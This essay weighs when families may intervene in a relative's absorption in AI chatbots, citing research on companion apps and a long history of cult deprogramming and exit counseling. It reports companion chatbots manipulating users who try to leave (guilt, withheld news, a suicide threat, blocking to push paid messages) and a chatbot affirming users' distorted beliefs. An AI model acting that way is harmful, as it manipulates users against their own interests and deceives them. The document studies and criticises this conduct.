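De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps by having a language model play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon or hurting the companion, while others held back a piece of news or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which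 suggests that companies can build companions that let users leave without manipulating them.

To test the tactics, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, those who received an ordinary farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those whose companion replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies lengthened the conversation, because people were curious or wrote back in anger rather than because they enjoyed it.

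The experiment shows that these messages can hold people's attention for a minute or two. It is weaker evidence that the messages override a wish to leave, because the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye. Curiosity about the "one more thing" could also explain why people replied. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. But these participants had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and a plea from a companion of two years might affect them more. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that in earlier research by De Freitas, about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

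*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026) describes interviews with 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman planned to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt that decision. Another had a companion that blocked her whenever they quarreled, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. A third told her companion that she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left.

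The last example is the most alarming, although the company may not have planned it. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book, so the threat may have come from the role. The woman knew he was not real but was still frightened. She left, as did five other participants. Chen and Hiniker studied only 16 volunteers, some of whom were recruited after posting publicly about their relationships, so the study cannot show how common any of this is.

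In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort reality, and 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of what they believed, and most still believed it when the conversation ended.

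The usual cause was Claude agreeing with something the user already thought; it rarely invented things outright. Users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. They also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to other conversations. A person who keeps asking for reassurance is clearly taking part, but that doesn't mean they agreed to be misled, since someone who asks "am I crazy?" presumably wants a true answer.

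### Does manipulation void consent?

Advertisers try to make people want things, and human partners plead, sulk and ask each other to stay a little longer when one of them is leaving. People usually regard the resulting choices as the chooser's own. Influence alone is not enough to void consent, since almost everyone who agrees to marry has been influenced by their partner.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgment, and coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives. A human partner who pleads with someone to stay has feelings at stake. When a companion chatbot pleads, the user can see the plea but may not realize that the chatbot makes similar pleas to other people who say goodbye, or that the company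 earns more when users stay.

By this definition, some farewell messages are manipulative, but that does not mean the whole relationship is involuntary. A manipulative message may keep a woman talking ten minutes longer than she intended, and she may still have good reasons for coming back the next day. The case for lost consent is stronger if she has repeatedly tried to stop, or if she stays because she believes that a conscious being will die without her. In the second case, she is acting under a kind of duress that depends on her false belief about what the chatbot is.

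If hidden influence is the problem, the obvious first remedy is to reveal it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarizes the farewell research, reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. A daughter could show her father the list of tactics and let him judge for himself. If he recognizes the tactics and still wants to talk to his companion, it is harder for her to say the choice isn't his.

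Mill saw considerable force in the argument that society may restrict those who profit from encouraging others' bad habits, such as the keepers of gambling houses, so that people can decide for themselves. He did not settle whether it is fair to punish the keeper while the gambler goes free. On the same reasoning, if a companion chatbot discourages people from leaving, that is a better reason to regulate its maker than to control its user. Chen and Hiniker likewise advise designers to let users end a relationship without resistance.

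*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, offers another way to think about the second premise. Its contributors reject the idea that an autonomous person is someone nobody else has shaped. People learn to make their own choices through relationships, and bad relationships can damage their confidence in their own judgment. A chatbot should therefore be judged by how well the person can think and choose while using it. A man who discusses its advice with friends and sometimes ignores it is in a much better position than one who has dropped everyone else and asks its permission to go out. By the same standard, relatives who mock the person's judgment and make his decisions for him may damage his autonomy as much as the chatbot does. Sharma and colleagues argue similarly that a chatbot that substitutes its own values for the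 user's may disempower them, even if it is meant to help.

Many companion users would object to this discussion because it treats them as possible patients. They often know what they are talking to. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he was still deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him. An autistic participant, who felt that his family did not understand him, thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped his mental health. Earlier interviews showed that some users hide such relationships because they expect to be called delusional.

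Once a family has decided that someone is ill, it can read almost anything as a symptom, including defending the companion (denial) or getting upset (dependence). An outsider who wants to be fair should decide beforehand what would count as evidence that the person is fine, and then accept it. But someone who says they are well may be mistaken, especially in a manic episode. The 16 people in this study were well enough to give an hour-long interview, so they may not represent people who are more seriously ill.

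### Whether the outsider can help

An outsider who is right about the harm can still make it worse by interfering. Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct was that the public would probably interfere "wrongly, and in the wrong place". He also expected anyone with some independence to rebel, and perhaps to do the opposite of what others demanded. A person pressured to give up a chatbot can rebel by talking to it in private and telling it everything, and it may well agree with them.

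Mill was thinking mainly of the public, which knows and cares little about the people it judges. He acknowledged that people have a real interest in the well-being of those to whom they are strongly attached. A wife may know that her husband always stops sleeping before he becomes ill, and she will have to live with the results if she is wrong. But as the Human Line Project reports showed, relatives often don't know what the chatbot has been saying, so she may correctly see that her husband is getting worse and still be wrong about the reason.

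She also has to compare each step with what would probably happen without it. Deleting an app may take away his only company at night, and he can reinstall it in a minute. If the step makes him trust her less, he may stop telling her how he is, and she will be less able to help in an emergency. The third premise therefore has to be true of the particular step she has in mind, even if it's clear that somebody ought to do something.

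### From persuading to compelling

Outsiders can persuade, pressure, deceive or compel the person. Each generally needs more justification than the one before, because it leaves the person less able to judge and decide for themselves.

Persuading means giving someone reasons they can examine and reject. A friend may say the theory looks wrong, offer to find a physicist, or describe how much the person has changed since spring. Mill allowed people to offer advice and even to thrust it on someone who had not asked for it. Honest concern is enough to justify persuasion, even if none of the four premises is certain. But a friend who raises the same subject at every meal has begun to pressure the person.

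Pressing someone means attaching an unpleasant consequence to refusal, such as a quarrel, a withheld loan or the threat of a breakup. Some of these consequences are fair. Mill thought people had a right to avoid company they dislike, and that someone who behaves foolishly must accept the natural consequences of other people's low opinion, but he objected to inflicting consequences as a punishment. A woman who can no longer share a bed with a man who talks to a chatbot all night may tell him so, and may leave. A father who does not mind seeing his son but refuses to until the son deletes the app is punishing him. That kind of pressure requires good evidence of harm and some reason to think it will work.

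Deception gives the person false reasons or hides what the outsider is doing. A relative might invent a news story about a chatbot that killed someone, secretly change the app's instructions, or write to the chatbot while pretending to be the user. Arneson considers someone who exaggerates the dangers of smoking so that a woman named Sally will not smoke. The liar replaces her judgment of what matters with their own, and she never gets the chance to object. If an absorbed person already suspects a conspiracy, discovering the lie will also confirm to them that their family is part of it. Deception would be justified only if all four premises held, there was strong evidence for each, and honest methods could not deal with the danger in time.

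Compelling someone means removing the option, for example by taking the phone, locking the account or keeping the person in a room. It usually needs legal authority as well as a moral argument. A relative who stops someone from jumping off a roof does not have to wait for either, because there is no time to find out whether the choice is voluntary. The long dispute over whether cults could brainwash their members was partly about whether families could claim the same excuse for holding someone for days.

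Compulsion comes last because families who use it generally do more damage when they turn out to be wrong. Some people reasonably object that deception should come last, because a person can see force and protest against it but can't protest a lie they haven't detected. The order is best used to compare steps of similar size and duration. Keeping a drunk friend's car keys overnight is compulsion, but it is a milder wrong than deceiving that friend for a year.

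The fourth premise rules out skipping a conversation because it would be awkward or because the family has already made up its mind. It does not require an outsider to try every milder step first, since in the bridge example there is no time for advice. The Mental Capacity Act similarly requires anyone acting for a person who lacks capacity to consider whether a less restrictive option would serve the purpose. Sometimes the person has made this easier by deciding in advance who may step in and how.

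### Three cases

Three invented cases show how the premises work together.

A 76-year-old man whose wife died two years ago talks to an AI companion for an hour or two most evenings, which his daughter finds unbearably sad. He sleeps well, plays cards on Thursdays, can afford the subscription, and knows that the companion is software.

The argument fails because its first premise is false. His daughter might reply that living with an illusion harms him. *The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026) argues that a chatbot cannot be a true friend, since it has no consciousness or intentions and cannot be held accountable. Aristotle also required friends to wish each other well. On an Epicurean view, however, a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear and increases well-being, and reciprocity may not be necessary. The widower does not have to settle this dispute. He knows he is talking to a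 chatbot and likes it, and even a hard paternalist would need to point to some harm to justify interfering. His daughter may tell him about the farewell tactics, say that she worries, and invite him to dinner more often. She should not threaten to keep his grandchildren away. If he starts skipping the card game because the companion is "lonely", she has a new reason to ask questions.

The second case is a 43-year-old accountant with a wife and two children. He has resigned because a chatbot assured him he had discovered a new source of energy. He sleeps about six hours a night and can explain what his family will live on for the next four months.

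The risk of harm is real and extends to the children. His choice may rest on a factual mistake, which on Feinberg's account makes it less than fully voluntary. But plenty of people leave good jobs for bad ideas, and the unwise-decision rule protects them. His wife needs to know how he handles contrary evidence. If he agrees to have an engineer test the device and to go back to work should it fail, he is probably making a foolish choice of his own. She can argue with him, ask him to see whether his employer would take him back, and keep her own wages where he can't spend them. She can tell him truthfully that she will not stay if they lose the house. She should not write to his employer in his name. If he dismisses every test and concludes that the engineer works for an oil company, she should suspect a delusion and seek medical help. Even then, he may lack capacity for decisions about the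 invention but still be able to make others.

In the third case, a 30-year-old woman with schizophrenia stopped taking her antipsychotic medication six days ago. A chatbot told her that she had been misdiagnosed. She seems well and shares a flat with her brother.

The possible harm is severe and may be hard to reverse, so under Feinberg's sliding scale her choice must be clearly voluntary. Whether it is depends on why she stopped. If she has lived with the side effects for years, knows that she may relapse and prefers to take the risk, the decision may be her own even though a chatbot encouraged it. If she stopped only because she believes the chatbot's claim that she was never ill, she is more like the man who does not know the bridge is unsafe. The illness may also be returning already and have taken away her ability to weigh the evidence, but under the Mental Capacity Act her diagnosis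 alone does not prove that she lacks capacity.

Her brother has time to warn her, but perhaps not much. He should ask her today what the chatbot told her and what she thinks will happen without the drug. He can offer to call the prescriber with her, since a doctor may be able to lower the dose or change the medication, and stopping suddenly has risks. He should not crush the tablets into her food, however frightened he is. She could not consent to the dose or report a bad reaction to it, and if she found out, she might stop trusting him and the food she is given. If she stops sleeping, becomes suspicious or can no longer follow the conversation, he has reason to call for urgent help without her agreement.

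If she understands the risk, has listened to the doctor and still refuses, Feinberg would leave the decision to her. Arneson could support overriding it if the danger were great enough and the interference small. Her brother might use that argument to justify one more unwelcome phone call, but it would not justify months of forced injections.

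## Deprogramming: why force was used on cult members and given up

In the 1970s and 1980s, hundreds of North American parents hired strangers to seize their grown children, hold them against their will and argue them out of a new religion. They called this deprogramming. It was aimed at members of high-demand groups, often called cults, which ask for most of a member's time, money and loyalty. The parents believed that someone else had taken over their child's mind, and relatives of people absorbed in chatbots sometimes believe much the same. Deprogramming is the nearest thing to a test of compulsion, though an unplanned one. By the mid-1990s, forced deprogramming of adults had almost ended in North America.

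### What a forced deprogramming involved

Ted Patrick, who coined the word "deprogramming" in 1971, was Governor Ronald Reagan's community relations representative in California. He became interested in the new groups when one of them, the Children of God, tried to convert his son and nephew. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) recounts that Patrick decided these groups "programmed" people and that only force could restore their independent thinking. Stephen Kent is a sociologist, and Joseph Szimhart is a former deprogrammer, so Szimhart has a stake in how people remember the practice. He estimates that perhaps fewer than 10% of his roughly 300 cases involved seizing anyone.

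The parents had reason to be frightened. Students dropped out of university, stopped speaking to their families and sometimes vanished. In the mid-1970s Americans watched Patricia Hearst, a kidnapped heiress, take up arms alongside her captors. In 1978 followers of Jim Jones died in a mass murder-suicide in Guyana.

*Deprogramming Religious Cultists* (Siegel, 1978) describes the usual steps, drawing partly on Patrick's own book. The team waited until the member was alone in the street, or lured them out with a false story about an illness or death in the family. In one case, a father threw his son headfirst into a car. The young man broke free and shouted for the police. Patrick then grabbed him by the crotch, squeezed until he doubled up, and shoved him into the back seat.

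The team then took the member to a secure place, such as an upstairs room with the windows nailed shut and the telephone removed. Large men guarded the way out. For days, deprogrammers and former members pointed out contradictions in the group's teachings, described how its leaders spent the money, and talked about the parents' grief. A member who renounced the group went home or to a rehabilitation center. Many then went through a period that deprogrammers called "floating," in which they drifted between their old and new ways of thinking and often longed to go back.

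Some descriptions are much worse, but they rest partly on forged evidence. Siegel's article mentions deprogrammers who starved their captives, packed them in ice, stripped them or had sex with them. These details come from a manual dedicated to Patrick, which Kent and Szimhart identify as a fake. Papers that the FBI seized from the Church of Scientology in 1977 strengthened suspicions that Scientologists had produced it. The American Civil Liberties Union received the manual as a factual account, and condemned deprogramming a month after the conference where it circulated. There were also real abuses. People who worked with deprogrammers later described beatings, handcuffs and weapons in a minority of cases, and in 1992 the deprogrammer Galen Kelly kidnapped the wrong woman.

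### Asking a court for control

Some parents tried to get legal permission first. In 1975 the parents of an 18-year-old member of the Unification Church, the Korean religious movement led by Sun Myung Moon, asked a court in Washington, D.C. for a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a detained person before a judge. According to Siegel, the court examined the church's methods and found no evidence of hypnosis or thought control. Winning would have done the parents little good, because the judge could only have freed their daughter, and she could then have gone back to the church.

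Conservatorships were more useful to them. These court orders give one adult legal control over another judged unable to manage their own affairs. Legislators had intended them mainly for people who were old, ill or easily cheated out of their property. Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly granted temporary conservatorships to the parents of group members, sometimes without hearing from the member. The Freedom of Thought Foundation in Tucson, Arizona, used such orders to remove more than 70 young people from various groups in just over a year.

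The California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) ended most of this. The parents of five adult members of the Unification Church had asked for 30-day conservatorships to have them deprogrammed. After a hearing of more than two weeks, the trial judge granted all five, explaining that he could see the parents' love and did not need to go beyond it. Two members eventually had their orders overturned. The other three had left the case by then, having signed papers accepting their parents' control within three weeks of the trial judge's decision. Parents could take the signatures as proof that their children only needed time away from the church. The members' lawyers said they could not tell whether the first of the three had signed freely.

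The court rejected the conservatorships on three grounds. The law allowed a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons." The judges thought this made some sense for property, where a court can measure a loss, but was far too vague for beliefs, since advertisers and salesmen try to influence everyone. They also held that the state may not confine adults for treatment unless they are gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide their own food, clothing or shelter, and none of the five was. Finally, a judge who asks whether faith or coercion changed someone's life has to examine the faith itself, which the constitutional protection of religion forbids. The court wrote that allowing less protection would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control."

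*Katz* bound only California courts, but judges elsewhere became more cautious, with exceptions including a Montana judge who in 1980 gave a couple control over their 34-year-old daughter. Parents' groups also asked legislators for a law written for their situation. By 1981 seven states had such bills, among them New York, Texas and Ohio. A year later the Kansas House passed one that would have given parents a clear right to retrieve their children for deprogramming, and the Vermont Senate had already approved a similar bill. These attempts failed repeatedly, largely because opponents expected such laws to cause worse problems than they solved.

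### The dispute over brainwashing

Defenders of deprogramming thought it was compatible with religious freedom. They argued that freedom of religion depends on freedom of thought, which a group takes away when it controls its members' minds, and that seizing the member would restore it. They were claiming that force was soft paternalism, in the sense discussed earlier, because the member had never really chosen. Their argument therefore depended on whether "brainwashing" happened.

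The word "brainwashing" came from accounts of Chinese re-education and of prisoner-of-war camps in Korea, where captors controlled food, sleep and information until some prisoners adopted their views. In *Katz*, former members described a milder version of these conditions. One had worked on fundraising teams from 7 a.m. to 1 a.m., six days a week. Recruiters had first approached him on behalf of an "International Ideal City Project" without mentioning the church. He had learned to blame any doubts about the group on his own inability to see what was right, so he did not think he could have freely chosen to leave. A father testified that his daughter, once curious and critical, had become childlike and artificially cheerful.

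The parents' psychiatrist spent about 75 minutes with each member and found short attention spans, poor memories and fixed smiles, which he attributed to "coercive persuasion." But he said one of the women had no symptoms of any standard mental disorder and was not hypnotized. A psychologist working with him thought the members' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war. The members' experts reported normal test results. Their psychiatrist called coercive persuasion a speculative theory unless there were drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear, and he saw only ordinary religious devotion in these members. One of the five had left the church, thought about it for four days and gone back.

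The appeal judges said that reasonable people could differ over this evidence. Almost anything could count as a symptom, a weakness that families of chatbot users should notice. The psychiatrist took a smile in response to a hostile question as a sign of emotional damage and a firm answer as a sign of programming, so someone who was simply happy in the church would have found it hard to prove.

Critics thought the strongest evidence against brainwashing was how many people left on their own. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, followed about 1,000 people who had attended Unification Church workshops near London in 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. These figures are hard to reconcile with irresistible control. Kent and Szimhart quote two other critics, Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony, who found it far-fetched to compare groups with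 such rapid turnover to prison camps.

Studies of former members give lower figures. About a third of the former members in two surveys, and 39% in another, had left without being deprogrammed. These are shares of the people who got out, so they don't measure how many members leave in a given year. They probably also understate voluntary departure, because researchers found many of their subjects through organizations that opposed cults, and someone who grew bored and went home had little reason to contact one.

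High turnover shows that most people could resist the group, but a minority may still have been unable to, and it does not show that the group was harmless. Michael Langone, a psychologist who counseled families, complained that both sides wrongly assumed high turnover would mean that groups did not manipulate anyone. Critics of deprogramming accepted that conclusion, while supporters disliked it and so denied that members were leaving. Langone thought it possible that most members could leave and that some groups still deceived and exploited them.

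The other main objection was that deprogramming was itself coercive persuasion. Deprogrammers held people captive, controlled whom they saw, repeated one message for days, and released them when they agreed. According to the members' psychiatrist, captivity was one of the conditions that could make coercive persuasion more than a speculative theory. Most of the religious groups relied instead on persuasion, manipulation or deception, without locking anyone in.

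Defenders of deprogramming could reply that the captivity was brief, that some members recovered during it from the group's exhausting schedule, and that most did not go back to the group even though they were later free to. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that deprogrammers replaced one form of control with another. But a family still can't tell, on the fifth day, whether the person in the locked room has changed their mind or has worked out what to say to be released.

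### How often force worked

Langone's survey, published in 1984, is the best-known attempt to learn how deprogrammings turned out. He printed a questionnaire in *The Advisor*, a newspaper for people worried about cults, and 94 parents replied. Deprogrammers had forcibly taken the children of 62 of them. The deprogrammings lasted 8.5 days on average, and 23 of the 62 children (37%) went back to the group. Six of those later left on their own, and 17 stayed. Ten of the 62 deprogrammings led to lawsuits. Still, only seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving the child in the group would have.

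The respondents were self-selected. About 1,500 parents received the newspaper, so only around 6% replied, and all of them had already taken an interest in a publication critical of cults. Langone thought the lawsuit rate of 16% was too high, because he believed parents who had been in court were especially likely to respond. The failure rate has a little more support. In an informal count in Montreal, 8 of 23 people returned to their groups, and even advocates of deprogramming admitted to failing in 20% to 25% of cases. Kent and Szimhart repeat Langone's estimate that between a quarter and a third of forced deprogrammings failed.

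A more serious problem is that the survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many members would have left without being seized. Suppose deprogrammers seize 100 members and 63 stay out. If 40 of those 63 would have left within a year or two anyway, the 100 abductions freed 23 people who would otherwise have left later or never. Force achieved more than this example suggests if parents used it mostly on the members least likely to leave, which they may have done. Langone also thought that some members who would have left after a respectful conversation stayed because they were angry about being seized.

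The parents' verdict is also hard to interpret, because they had chosen the deprogramming and often paid $10,000 or more for it, which gave them reasons to think it worthwhile. Langone did not ask their children. Most of the parents who regretted it said their relationship with the child had become much worse. One said the group had welcomed her son back as a hero, and groups that had predicted persecution could now cite deprogramming as an example of it.

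Deprogrammers preferred to cite a survey of more than 400 former members of 48 groups, published in 1982 by the journalists Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, and many parents took its findings as scientific proof. Those who had been deprogrammed said they had needed an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported fewer than half as many long-term effects. But a survey of former members leaves out everyone who went back to the group after a failed deprogramming. In Langone's sample, that was more than a third. The deprogrammed may also have recovered faster because their families paid for rehabilitation and took them in.

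In 1987, however, the sociologists James Lewis and David Bromley reported that former members who had been forcibly deprogrammed described more symptoms than people who had left without help. They suspected that deprogrammers had taught people to see ordinary distress as damage done by the cult. That comparison could also be skewed, since parents may have sent deprogrammers after the children who were already in the worst condition.

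The researcher Steve Dubrow-Eichel observed a five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member, who left the group afterward. Kent and Szimhart believe this may be the only academic study of its kind. The team briefly used coercion when they first confronted the man, but not after that. Dubrow-Eichel had expected a series of confrontations and was surprised by how rare they were. Most of the time, the five deprogrammers taught, discussed morals and built something like a therapist's relationship with the man, although only one of them had professional training in communication.

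This was a single successful case, and the team may have behaved unusually well because an observer was present. Even so, it suggests that conversation was mainly what persuaded the person, and that force mainly got them to sit down for it. Bromley's research on the Unification Church supports this. Deprogrammers there began to find that they often did just as well without coercion, and that a failed attempt without it did less damage to the family. If so, force was not the least intrusive step that would work, at least for members who were willing to talk. Practitioners gradually replaced it with exit counseling, a planned conversation that the member may leave at any time.

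### Necessity and the Jason Scott verdict

Deprogrammers who ended up in court often admitted seizing someone but claimed necessity, a defense that excuses a person who breaks the law to prevent something worse, such as a driver who runs a red light to get a bleeding passenger to a hospital. Juries were often sympathetic. In 1993, Szimhart won a trial in Idaho over a failed deprogramming because the jury thought that he and a colleague might have broken the law but had probably needed to.

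The defense makes most sense when there is no time to do anything else, as in Mill's example of the man on the unsafe bridge. A team that has rented a house, hired guards and set aside a week has had time to consult a lawyer or ask a judge. A long-term worry about someone's life is not an emergency, even when the fear is sincere.

The case that ended the practice began in Washington State, where Kathy Tonkin had taken her children to a Pentecostal church, left it, and become convinced that it was harming the three sons who stayed. A volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network, a national organization that informed the public about cults, referred her to a deprogrammer named Rick Ross. He persuaded the two younger boys, aged 16 and 13, to leave. This was legal because they were minors and their mother had consented, but her eldest son, Jason Scott, was 18, so she could not consent for him.

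In January 1991, three men grabbed Scott, handcuffed him, taped his mouth and put him in a van while his mother looked on, according to Phoenix New Times' *What’s $2.995 Million Between Former Enemies?*. They held him in a beach house for five days while Ross argued with him about his church. Scott then pretended to agree and escaped. A criminal jury acquitted the four men in 1994, but in 1995 a civil jury awarded Scott $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. "It's torn apart my family," he told The Seattle Times in *Man Wins $5 Million In Deprogramming Suit* (1995).

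The network's share was $1,087,500, which bankrupted it. In 1988, it had banned its officers, board members and paid staff from taking part in involuntary deprogramming. But in *Scott v. Ross* (1998), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court found enough evidence that the network's members routinely sent callers to deprogrammers who used force, and that the volunteer had told Tonkin that abduction was the only way to deprogram Scott properly. Seven judges objected when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in 1998. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for them that the network had known nothing about the referral, and that the verdict had silenced an organization because of what one unpaid volunteer did. By the time the case ended, opponents had taken over the network's name, The Seattle Times reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999).

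Scott's lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, had long represented the Church of Scientology, which had its own quarrel with the network. Tonkin claimed that Moxon had pushed her son into suing, which Moxon denied. Late in 1996, Scott reconciled with his mother after almost six years, dismissed Moxon, and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services. Scott's new lawyer warned people not to take the settlement as approval of deprogramming.

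### Confinement by families in Japan

Deprogramming lasted longer in Japan, where the police were reluctant to interfere. USCIRF (2013), a US government commission on religious freedom, reported that abductions had fallen sharply since the 1990s but still happened every year, mostly to members of the Unification Church. It also reported that the authorities treated them as family matters. A civil court also dismissed a suit from the late 1990s in which a church member accused relatives and pastors of abduction and confinement in an apartment, according to a judgment on the Courts of Japan website.

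Toru Goto's family went further than almost any other, confining him from 1995 until February 2008 to make him give up the Unification Church, which he never did. Fautré's *Kidnappers and deprogrammers to pay dozens of million yen* (2014) reports that the Tokyo High Court ordered his brother, sister-in-law and sister to pay 22 million yen, about €150,000 at the time. It also held a deprogrammer liable for 11 million yen and a pastor for 4.4 million. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the appeals on September 29, 2015, according to FOREF's *Final victory for Mr. Touru Goto* (2015). Both accounts come from groups that campaigned on Goto's side, but the US State Department's *Japan 2015 International Religious Freedom Report* confirms the outcome and that relatives had restrained him for more than 12 years.

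Few families would plan to lock someone up for 12 years, but the theory of brainwashing makes it hard to let the person go, because each refusal looks like further proof that they are still under control. A family that takes away a relative's phone "until he sees sense" has the same problem on a smaller scale, unless it decides in advance when to give it back.

Japanese courts distinguished between confining people and talking to them. Bitter Winter, a magazine sympathetic to new religions, describes a later case in Hiroshima in which the court ordered parents to pay damages to a married couple they had confined. The court did not hold a deprogrammer involved in the case liable, because he had only held a conversation.

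Other Japanese families have used force where no cult was involved. Some parents pay a company to remove a *hikikomori*, a recluse who withdraws from society and stays at home for months or years. Unseen Japan's *Hikidashi-ya* translates the name for such a company as "one who pulls (people) out." The Japan Times (2017) reported on a mother who had paid one about ¥5.7 million under a three-month contract. She and her daughter sued for around ¥17 million, saying that the company had taken the daughter from home by force, held her under threat of violence and failed to help her.

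A judgment in Courts of Japan (2019) matches this suit in its dates and amounts. It awarded ¥4.5 million to one plaintiff, evidently the mother who had hired the company, and ¥550,000, about an eighth as much, to the other, who says that strangers dragged her out of her home. In a 2021 request to the head of the National Public Safety Commission, the Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan listed confinement and violence among the abuses of such companies. It added that some people who escaped ended up back in the companies' facilities, and that the police made the harm worse by not accepting complaints. Recluses are in some ways closer to absorbed chatbot users than cult members are, since they have withdrawn to their own rooms and no group is holding them. Their parents were also desperate enough to believe a company that promised results.

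### Court-ordered family meetings

A 2017 proposal would keep part of the old conservatorships without the abduction. A court would order the member to meet the family, and the member would then decide whether to stay in the group. This is far milder than holding someone in a locked house for a week, and it might help parents whose child has moved into a commune that turns away visitors.

The meeting would still be compulsory, however, and it is unclear who could be ordered to attend. The proposal endorses the standard in *Katz*. If a judge had to meet that standard by finding a member gravely disabled before ordering a meeting, hardly any members would qualify, because most can feed and clothe themselves. With a lower standard, the court would be forcing competent adults to listen to criticism of their beliefs. The proposal also concedes that the member will probably have to choose between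 leaving the group and losing the family. A person given that choice in a meeting they could not refuse may well agree to anything, as Scott did.

Such an order would give most families of chatbot users access they already have. A husband who talks to a chatbot all night is usually at home with his wife, and a judge cannot make him listen to her.

### How a chatbot differs from a high-demand group

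Cults and chatbots do resemble each other. Recruiters flatter a lonely student by offering warmth and a part in saving the world, and a sycophantic chatbot may flatter its user by telling him that he has made a historic discovery. Both can take up the time a person used to spend with others, and both can turn him against his family. Siegel reports that the Unification Church told members that relatives who opposed their commitment were doing the work of Satan. A chatbot rarely has a doctrine about relatives, but it may well agree with a user who complains that his sister doesn't understand him.

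The groups did much of this on purpose and through other people. Members of the Unification Church ate, washed, prayed and raised money together, and anyone who wavered had to face friends who still believed. A chatbot user has no leader to obey and usually no fellow members to disappoint. Leaving should be easier in that respect, since the user keeps their home, their job and whatever friends they still have. But deprogrammers relied on former members who had believed the same things and could explain why they stopped. A church also has one set of teachings, which an outsider can study beforehand. Someone who has worked out a private theory of physics with a chatbot may be the only person who has ever believed it, so nobody else can tell them what it was like to give it up.

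Force is also less useful against a chatbot. Abducting a cult member at least separated them from the group, and parents could hope that a few weeks away would weaken its influence. A person can return to a chatbot as soon as they borrow a phone or use a library computer. To prevent that, the family would have to control every device within the person's reach for as long as the person wanted to go back.

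*Katz* still applies when a relative is absorbed by a chatbot rather than a religion, because religious freedom was only one of the court's grounds. Whatever an adult believes, they must be gravely disabled before the state can take away their liberty for treatment. Families may have a better claim to medical help than the parents of cult members did, since a belief that nobody else shares is more likely to be a delusion than a creed with thousands of followers. But that is a reason to call a doctor, who has legal powers and duties that a hired deprogrammer never had.

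The most useful difference between a cult and a chatbot is that a company makes the chatbot and can change it. Parents could not change what Moon preached. The most they could hope for was to make deception expensive. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California allowed two former members to sue the Unification Church for fraud because its recruiters had hidden who they were. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* that the judges fully protected the church's beliefs but not its conduct. A chatbot company can train its model to question a grandiose theory or to let users say goodbye without waiting for a verdict, and the change reaches people whose families have never noticed a problem. But it also reaches users who weren't harming themselves or anyone else, and they may suddenly find that a companion they were fond of has a different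 personality.

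## Exit counseling: persuading someone who is free to leave

In exit counseling, relatives and one or more hired counselors talk with a group member for several days, and the member may walk out at any time. Some practitioners now offer what they call thought reform consultation, in which the family prepares for longer.

*Deprogramming*, a practitioners' account published by the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), describes the purpose of exit counseling as giving the member enough information to make a fully informed choice. This is a more modest aim than most families expect. By that standard, a meeting can succeed even if the member listens to everything and goes back to the group, though a parent who has paid several thousand dollars for it may disagree.

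### From the first call to the follow-up

A parent or spouse usually makes the first call, and the counselor has to decide whether there is reason to act. Exit counselors use an interview and a questionnaire partly to turn away families with the wrong motive, such as parents who mainly object to their son's plan to marry someone of another race. ICSA says such requests are rare. Kent and Szimhart quote practitioners who think the most important question is how the person has changed since joining. If nothing suggests that the group is harming the person, the counselor should go no further.

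The counselor then takes a history. William Goldberg, a therapist whose talk is among the conference papers Lennon (2015) introduces, lets the family do most of the talking for the first hour. He asks how the member has coped with losses, whether they can admit being wrong, and whom they confide in. He also asks about friendships, drugs and behavior before the group, because some of the symptoms may come from an illness that the group did not cause. Sometimes he suggests that the family wait and set a date to reassess.

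Meanwhile, the counselor studies the group's leader, history and vocabulary. The relatives then spend two or three days with the whole team, learning what the group teaches and practicing how to talk about it. The counselors watch how the relatives behave under pressure and decide who should not have a major part in the intervention. This is also the family's last good chance to call it off.

A relative then invites the member to talk. The counselor usually presents the situation as a family problem and asks the member to look at information that might help everyone deal with it. The meeting goes ahead only if the member agrees.

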